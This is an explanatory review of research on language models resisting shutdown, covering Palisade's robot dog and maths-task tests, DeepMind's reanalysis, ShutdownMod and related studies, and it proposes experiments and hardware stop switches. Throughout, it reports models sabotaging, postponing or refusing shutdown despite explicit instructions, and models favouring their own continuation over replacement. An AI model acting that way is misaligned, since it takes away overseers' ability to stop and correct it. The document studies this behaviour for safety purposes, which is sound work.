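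## Language models told to shut down before the task is finished

Pronovost and colleagues' simulated lander could not keep its supervisor from stopping it, but a language model that runs a robot through ordinary software may be able to. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a small demonstration of this in February 2026. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model used a robot dog's camera and movement commands to patrol a room with a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". After seeing a person press the button, the model prevented the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less frequent in simulation but did not eliminate it.

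This differs from InternVL's missed stops in household tasks, because the dog's patrol was unfinished and the model had seen the person press the button. Better judgement of completion would not have helped, because the model would have correctly judged the patrol unfinished. Its behaviour came from its earlier training and its instructions. It wasn't learning from reward during the patrol, so theories about how interruptions distort learning don't directly apply.

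### What ten trials can show

Three cases in ten trials are enough to show that the behaviour isn't confined to simulators and wasn't a freak event in this set-up. If the true rate were 1%, three or more cases would occur about once in 9,000 such experiments.

Ten trials are too few to estimate precisely how common the behaviour is. The 95% confidence interval for 3 in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. The rate looks lower on the physical robot than in simulation, but a robot with a true rate of 52% would still show the behaviour in three or fewer of ten trials about 14% of the time.

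Ten trials are also too few to test a remedy. If Palisade had run ten more physical trials with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown, and the model had complied every time, chance alone would still produce a gap of three cases to none about one time in five. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 10%, Palisade would need about 60 trials with the instruction and 60 without it, and the results would still cover only one task in one room.

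A larger study suggests that simulation is sometimes a good substitute for physical tests. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave language models harmful instructions for a robot arm. Six models that chose positions for the gripper refused 18% of 612 physical trials and 19% of simulated ones. But three models that set joint angles refused 41% of 252 physical trials and only 31% of simulated ones. Models also refused 73% of harmful requests in text but only 18–25% once they controlled the simulated robot. Most evidence on why models resist shutdown comes from tests without a robot, so it may not apply to the dog either.

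### A model trying to finish its task

The dispute over the cause began with an earlier Palisade test in which models solved simple maths problems on a computer. Partway through, the models received a message that asking for the next problem would shut the machine down. Some models subverted the shutdown. One interpretation is self-preservation, meaning the models tried to keep running for their own sake.

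Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a plainer explanation. The company's interpretability team rebuilt the test and read the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the model had been told to expect a shutdown but did not comply, it wrote that it had to complete its main task, or at least save its progress. The team then varied the instructions and the timing of the shutdown, running 1,000 episodes of each version.

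| Version of the test | Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one after a wipe | 100% |
| No priority stated, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in all 500 episodes of each of the last three versions.

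The 7% in the first row overstates how common resistance was, because the team counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem as a failure, even if the model only tried to submit its answers early. The priority instruction also told the model to keep asking for problems, because Gemini had sometimes tried to accept a shutdown by no longer issuing commands. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore have come from explaining more clearly how to comply.

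Gemini's reasoning also often included the suspicion that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. This occurred in 33% of its failures without a warning and 89% with one. Failures without this suspicion fell from about 620 to about 18 per 1,000 episodes when a warning was given. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early, and a player may assume that the point is to get round the announcement.

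This evidence depends on the model's account of its own reasoning, which can be misleading. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson studied why the model Kimi K2.5 disclosed a company's secrets to investors. Removing the ethical concerns from the company's documents reduced disclosure the most, but the model most often cited a different reason. The changes in Gemini's behaviour are therefore stronger evidence than its explanations.

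### When explicit instructions fail

Palisade's later results are harder to attribute to unclear instructions. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete the task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials, even though they were explicitly told not to interfere.

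The strength, clarity and placement of the shutdown instruction affected how often models obeyed it. They obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user prompt, which holds the request itself. Schlatter and colleagues found this surprising, since developers normally use the system prompt for rules that should hold throughout.

In a small replication, resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. A participant in a one-week project run by BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, tested o4-mini 100 times with each of two sets of instructions. Under Palisade's instructions, which were to allow a shutdown even if the task was unfinished, the model resisted in about 15% of runs, compared with 23.4% in Palisade's own 1,000 runs. With DeepMind's wording, it never resisted. That result doesn't rule out occasional resistance, because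 a true rate of up to about 3% could still produce no cases in 100 runs.

Palisade's wording seems too clear to call ambiguous, since it directly addressed what to do about an unfinished task. A commenter on DeepMind's article similarly argued that someone told to hand over their pen if asked during a maths quiz would not normally hide it. DeepMind's team replied that the model often took the whole situation for a test. That may explain the failures, but it would mean that the model misjudged the situation rather than the instruction.

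### What each reading explains

When a model resists shutdown in the middle of a task, its goal could be either to finish the task or to keep running, because a shutdown would prevent both.

Full compliance after the task is finished fits the first reading better, because a model with a strong drive to keep running should resist then too. The effect of DeepMind's priority instruction is weaker evidence, since a model might prefer to keep running but still obey a clear order. The threat to wipe and replace the model has the same limitation, because DeepMind's team added it only to the version with the priority instruction. Compliance in that version was already 100%, so the test could reveal only a drive strong enough to override the instruction.

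Self-preservation easily explains why a model would resist shutdown despite explicit instructions to allow it, but it doesn't explain why the placement of those instructions should matter. A model that weighs one instruction against another might well behave differently depending on where each one appears.

In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya mention another possibility, a learned tendency to complete tasks no matter what. A model with this tendency could understand that it should shut down and still give the task more weight. This would explain the 97% without assuming that the model was confused or wanted to survive. It is also plausible because developers train such models by rewarding them for solving tasks.

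There is some evidence for self-preservation even when the model has no task to finish. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether to replace one AI system with another. In one version of each scenario the model was the system in use, and in the other it was the proposed replacement. Most of the instruction-tuned models recommended themselves in both versions of more than 40% of scenarios. But the bias was strongest when the two systems performed almost equally well and a slight tendency to argue for their assigned role could tip the answer. Recommending oneself is also a much milder act than preventing a shutdown.

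In the comments on DeepMind's article, the researchers and one commenter disagreed more about what the behavior implies than about what happened. The commenter argued that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, so a model can work out a new reason to resist shutdown in each task, even if it has no lasting wish to survive. The researchers accepted that a model might reason this way within a task, but were less worried about it if developers can overrule that reasoning with a sentence in the prompt. The commenter doubted that developers could anticipate and forbid every unwanted action.

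### Newer models and doubts about authority

The models in these tests are no longer the strongest. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer models by inserting a request to stop into recordings of software work. A model failed if it refused, postponed the shutdown or continued the task, so most failures were less serious than sabotage. The models could check whether the request came from an authorised operator.

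Across 63,000 tests, the failure rate was 0.8% to 3.6%, depending on the set of tasks. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, at 11.7% on one set, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. When models gave a reason, it was often that the task came first, that they had nearly finished, or that the request looked suspicious. In one case, Kimi K3 confirmed that the request was genuine but postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its work.

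In recordings of real developers' sessions, models failed 2.7% of the time after a plain request to stop working, but only 0.4% of the time after an emergency order to terminate. If the failures came mainly from a drive to keep running, we would expect more of them after the order to terminate. However, that order also mentioned a human overseer, which may have given it more authority.

Models can be less likely to shut down when they cannot check whether a request is authorized. When Biyani and colleagues removed the means of checking, Fable 5's failure rate on command-line tasks rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. But models that readily obey unverified requests are easy to stop without permission. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which failed only 4% of the time without the check, stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests hidden in files that it read during its work. The robot dog's model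 may also have doubted that the person at the button was entitled to press it, which would be a different explanation from self-preservation or confusion about priorities.

### An experiment that would separate the readings

In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) recommend changing one feature of a situation at a time, such as whether the model is under threat or whether interfering could make any difference. They tried this with 23 models in 11 scenarios. In one scenario, an office assistant could suppress a message that recommended discontinuing it. Instructions, and conflicts between the model's goals and people's goals, had some of the largest effects on misbehaviour. Threats to the model had less consistent effects, and whether the misbehaviour would work had little effect. These results are some evidence against a strong drive to survive, although the cues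 about whether misbehaviour would work were often subtle.

For the robot dog, the most useful experiment would separate the end of the patrol from the end of the model. It would give the dog a fixed number of rounds, since an open-ended patrol is never finished, and leave out any statement of priority, which could hide a weak preference. The two readings then make opposite predictions:

| Situation when the person presses the button | Model wants to finish the patrol | Model wants to keep running |
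|---|---|---|
| Patrol unfinished, but a second robot will complete it | Allows shutdown | Resists |
| Patrol unfinished, and only the dog switches off while the model keeps running | Resists | Allows shutdown |
| Patrol finished, and the operators will delete the model | Allows shutdown | Resists |

The model would have to believe what it was told, which is hard to ensure if it suspects a test. The researchers would also have to avoid adjusting the scenario until a threatened model resists and only then removing the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that resistance would probably fall after that change even if the threat had no effect, because the researchers had selected the original scenario for its unusually high rate of resistance.

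### Stopping a robot without the model's cooperation

A model can also break a clear priority rule because it follows rules poorly. In *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026) gave language models five safety rules for a humanoid robot and said these overrode any operator command. One rule required the robot to sit down and refuse to move when its battery fell below 15%. In text-only sessions of 100 commands, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the rules rarely or never. GPT-4o-mini broke them 3.8 times per session on average, and 7.2 times when the software summarized older messages. Self-preservation is an unlikely cause, since the other four rules concerned nearby people, a disconnected camera and the edge of the work area.

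Bajrami and colleagues therefore suggest that separate monitoring software, which does not depend on the model's judgement, should enforce fixed limits. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) proposes a legal duty to maintain the capacity to stop an AI agent at each site where someone can halt it. On a robot dog, a switch that directly cuts power to the motors would meet that aim better than a button that relies on software the model can alter. Developers would still need to know why a model resists shutdown to train it differently, but people could stop the robot before developers found the reason.
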